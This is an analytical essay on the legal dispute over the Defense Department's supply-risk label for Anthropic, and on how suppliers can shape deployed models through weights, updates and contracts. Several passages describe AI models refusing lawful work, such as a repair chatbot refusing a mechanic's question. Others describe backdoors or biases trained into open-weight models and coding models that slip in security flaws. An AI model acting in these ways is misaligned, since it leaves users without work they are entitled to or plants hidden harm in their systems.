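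This is a reasonable way to think about reliability. If a model refuses to analyse a radar picture during an air raid, the people being bombed are no safer because the refusal was well meant. Zero trust cannot overcome such a refusal, because an enforcement point can only block a model's actions.

The evidence for steps 2 and 4 is weaker than the logic. The main example of refusals in the California case came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. It had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, while the Department had Claude Gov, a separate version for national security users. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

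The military operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, the contractor, about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The record in California does not show whether the executive who asked was worried about the law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection to the use.

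The question could still alarm a planner, because a supplier that asks about one operation might object to the next. Thayer (2026) criticised the California decision on this ground in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that it gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The America First Policy Institute, which published the response, had a stake in the argument, since Thayer also filed a brief for the government in the appeal.

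### Anthropic's answer and the dissent

Anthropic replied that it has no back door into Claude and no remote "kill switch". The government offered no evidence against this in California, and the court treated the following points as undisputed. Once a copy of Claude is running on the Department's systems, Anthropic cannot open it, alter it, shut it down or read what users type. The copy does not change by itself. Engineers cannot patch it as they would a word processor, so changing it requires a new model, which cloud providers and the Department test before anyone uses it.

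The two limits were also only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see whether the Department was complying. By the end of the California case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the court found that "trust" was the only remaining factor specific to Anthropic.

These facts answer Michael's warning that the company might disable Claude mid-battle, but they don't fully answer the majority's point about new versions. Anthropic could train the next Claude to refuse a task that the present one performs, and inspecting the running copy would not reveal this. Testing the new version might, which is why the California court asked what was wrong with the Department's tests. The government's record contained no discussion of those tests.

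Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, also told the appeals judges that the government could simply not buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But contractors had built Claude into their own products, so the Department might have kept receiving it through their software even if it did not buy the model itself. The majority accepted that Hegseth preferred "a clean break" to examining every contractor's use, which would have taken time.

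The Department still seems to have had narrower options, such as excluding Claude from weapons and intelligence systems while letting contractors use it for routine paperwork. It is unclear whether officials considered such options, because the record in the California case did not describe any alternatives.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the 2018 act, the word "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson concluded that it must likewise mean a deliberately subversive and deceptive act. In her reading, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words describe different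 threats.

Henderson also pointed out that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, has a similar worry. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk.

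If openness about limits can lead to exclusion, some suppliers may say less about what their models won't do, and the Department's testers will have to find out themselves. That would also weaken security, because a customer can plan around an announced limit, for instance by using another model for that task, but learns of an undisclosed one only when the model refuses. On the other hand, the majority's reading lets the Department act before a failure without having to prove what a supplier intends, which it can rarely do.

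### What a supplier can change after delivery

A supplier can affect a model in several ways after selling it. A customer can block most of them by keeping a fixed copy of the weights on its own network, with no connection to the supplier.

| What the supplier might do | Effect of holding fixed weights | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Issue an update | Nothing changes until the customer installs it | The old version falls behind |
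| Switch the model off | The supplier has no connection through which to do it | An expiry date in the software that runs the model, or an end to support and new versions |
| Collect telemetry, meaning records of how people use the model | The records stay on the customer's network | Anything the customer sends when asking for help |
| Filter questions and answers with separate software | The customer can remove or replace the filter, if the contract allows | Nothing, once the filter is gone |
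| Train the model to refuse tasks or slant its answers | None, because this behaviour is in the weights | All of it, unless further training changes it |

Claude Gov already lacked several of these channels. According to the California court, Claude Gov had a monitor that scored each prompt for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

The last row of the table applies to every supplier. Google, OpenAI and the maker of Grok also train their models to refuse some requests. A contract that permits any lawful use binds the company but doesn't change the model's weights, so a supplier can sign in good faith and still deliver a model that refuses lawful military work.

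The repair chatbot could easily run into this. Army manuals explain how to destroy a truck that soldiers must abandon, so that the enemy can't use it. A general model trained for the public might mistake a mechanic's question about destroying an engine for a request for help with sabotage and refuse to answer, perhaps with the enemy a few kilometres away. This could happen even though nobody at the supplier had thought about Army trucks.

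The owner can look for such refusals before deployment, but a test that finds none only puts an upper limit on how common they are. Suppose the testers send the chatbot 1,000 typical requests and it refuses none. If *p* is the true refusal rate, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* is above about 0.3%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that. At 100,000 requests a week, however, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 300 refusals. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of request in the test, so if nobody asked about wrecking a truck, the testers still don't know whether the chatbot would refuse to answer.

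A customer that holds a model's weights is technically able to remove many of its refusals through further training. The contract may forbid this, however, and careless training can also remove useful caution. A chatbot trained never to refuse might also obey a planted instruction more readily.

The Department can keep the old version of a model running while it tests the new one, then switch if the results are good. This gives it an alternative to freezing a model forever or accepting each new version on trust, so the choice is less stark than the majority's remark about amber suggests. If a supplier released a version every six months and testing took three, the model in use would always be between three and nine months old. That delay would be a real disadvantage in fields where models improve quickly, such as finding software flaws, but it would hardly matter for tasks such as looking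 up an oil filter.

The Department could also keep a second supplier's model ready for important tasks, so that work can continue if one model refuses or its supplier withdraws. GenAI.mil offers three models, though they may share some weaknesses because their makers train them on similar data and for similar customers.

### Open weights and Chinese models

Some companies publish a model's weights for anyone to download. A customer can keep a copy of such an open-weight model, inspect it, retrain it or run it on an isolated network without the supplier's cooperation. The developer can't recall the copy or see what users ask. Open-weight models therefore appeal strongly to customers who worry mainly about a supplier's control.

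Many popular open-weight models are Chinese. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on their spread through American business. It lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool, among the users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The chairs call the trend a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build up open models of its own.

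In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Congress had already ordered the Department to keep its systems free of AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it. An administrator can search for files from the named developers, but the ban is harder to apply when somebody has retrained a model and renamed it. The retrained file's hash no longer matches the original's, so the buyer depends on the seller to disclose where the model came from.

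A Chinese model on a network with no outside connection can't send fault reports to Beijing, but it could still contain a hidden backdoor or a bias that its developers trained into it. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A bias about Taiwan would do little harm in a truck-repair chatbot, because users have no reason to ask it about Taiwan. A coding model that occasionally writes a subtle security flaw could do a great deal of harm, because its code may end up on networks where the model itself would not be allowed.

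A defense contractor might write software with a tool like Cursor and deliver only the finished program. A search of the Department's computers for banned models would find nothing, since the model stayed with the contractor. The Department would have to ask suppliers how they write their code as well as what they deliver.

The chairs warn that removing Chinese models later would take years. The Department's experience with Claude suggests that even a single supplier is hard to remove. The 180 days for removing Claude ran out around the beginning of September, but Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* describes work that remained. A model spread through thousands of private companies, with no central list of copies, would take far longer to find.

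A closed model from an American company has a known origin, but the customer depends on the company for new versions and often for permission to change anything. An open-weight Chinese model gives the customer control over its copy but little reason to trust how the developer made it. An American open-weight model would be the best choice for the Department where one is good enough, though the Department would still have to test what its developers trained it to do. A modest one would probably be good enough for the repair chatbot, which needs good manuals more than a brilliant model.

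### Section 1513 and contractor certification

Section 1513 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Department to draw up a security framework for the AI and machine learning that companies supply to it, covering dangers such as poisoned data, tampering, theft and dishonest employees. The Department must then add the framework to its contract rules and to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the program that checks whether contractors protect the Department's information.

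The Department can't place enforcement points inside a company's training cluster, but it can use contracts to require the company to control access there, keep logs and record where training data came from. If the chatbot's general model came from a company under such a contract, an intruder would find it harder to replace the model's weights before delivery. The chatbot's owner would also have a legal claim if the company had ignored the requirements.

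CMMC has three levels. Level 1 has 15 basic safeguards for ordinary contract information. Level 2 has 110 requirements for contractors that handle controlled unclassified information, and level 3 adds more for the most sensitive programs. The first phase began in November 2025 and relies mainly on self-assessment. The second phase was due to begin in November 2026 and would have required many level 2 contractors to pass an outside assessment, but it has been on hold since July.

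The first phase remains in force during the pause. Companies whose contracts include the program still have to assess themselves, report the result and have a senior official confirm it. A contract clause that predates CMMC still requires companies to protect controlled unclassified information and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. A company that lies about its compliance can be sued for defrauding the government.

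The Department has lost the independent check for now. A self-assessment costs less, which matters to a small firm, but the company has an interest in giving itself a good score. The loss also weakens section 1513, since AI requirements added to CMMC would have less force if nobody outside the company verified them. The 110 existing requirements cover areas such as accounts, logs and networks, and none deals specifically with model weights or training data, so a company could meet them all and still know little about what was in its training data.

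The framework would also have done little to prevent the dispute with Anthropic. It is meant to protect models from thieves, saboteurs and careless suppliers, whereas the Department objected to limits that Anthropic had stated openly in its contract. A more useful clause would require a supplier to list the kinds of task its model tends to refuse, give notice before a new version changes the list, and keep the old version available for perhaps a year. Anthropic could have signed this without giving up either of its limits. The Department would still have had to decide whether it could accept them, but it could have decided separately for each system and had a replacement ready where it could not accept them.
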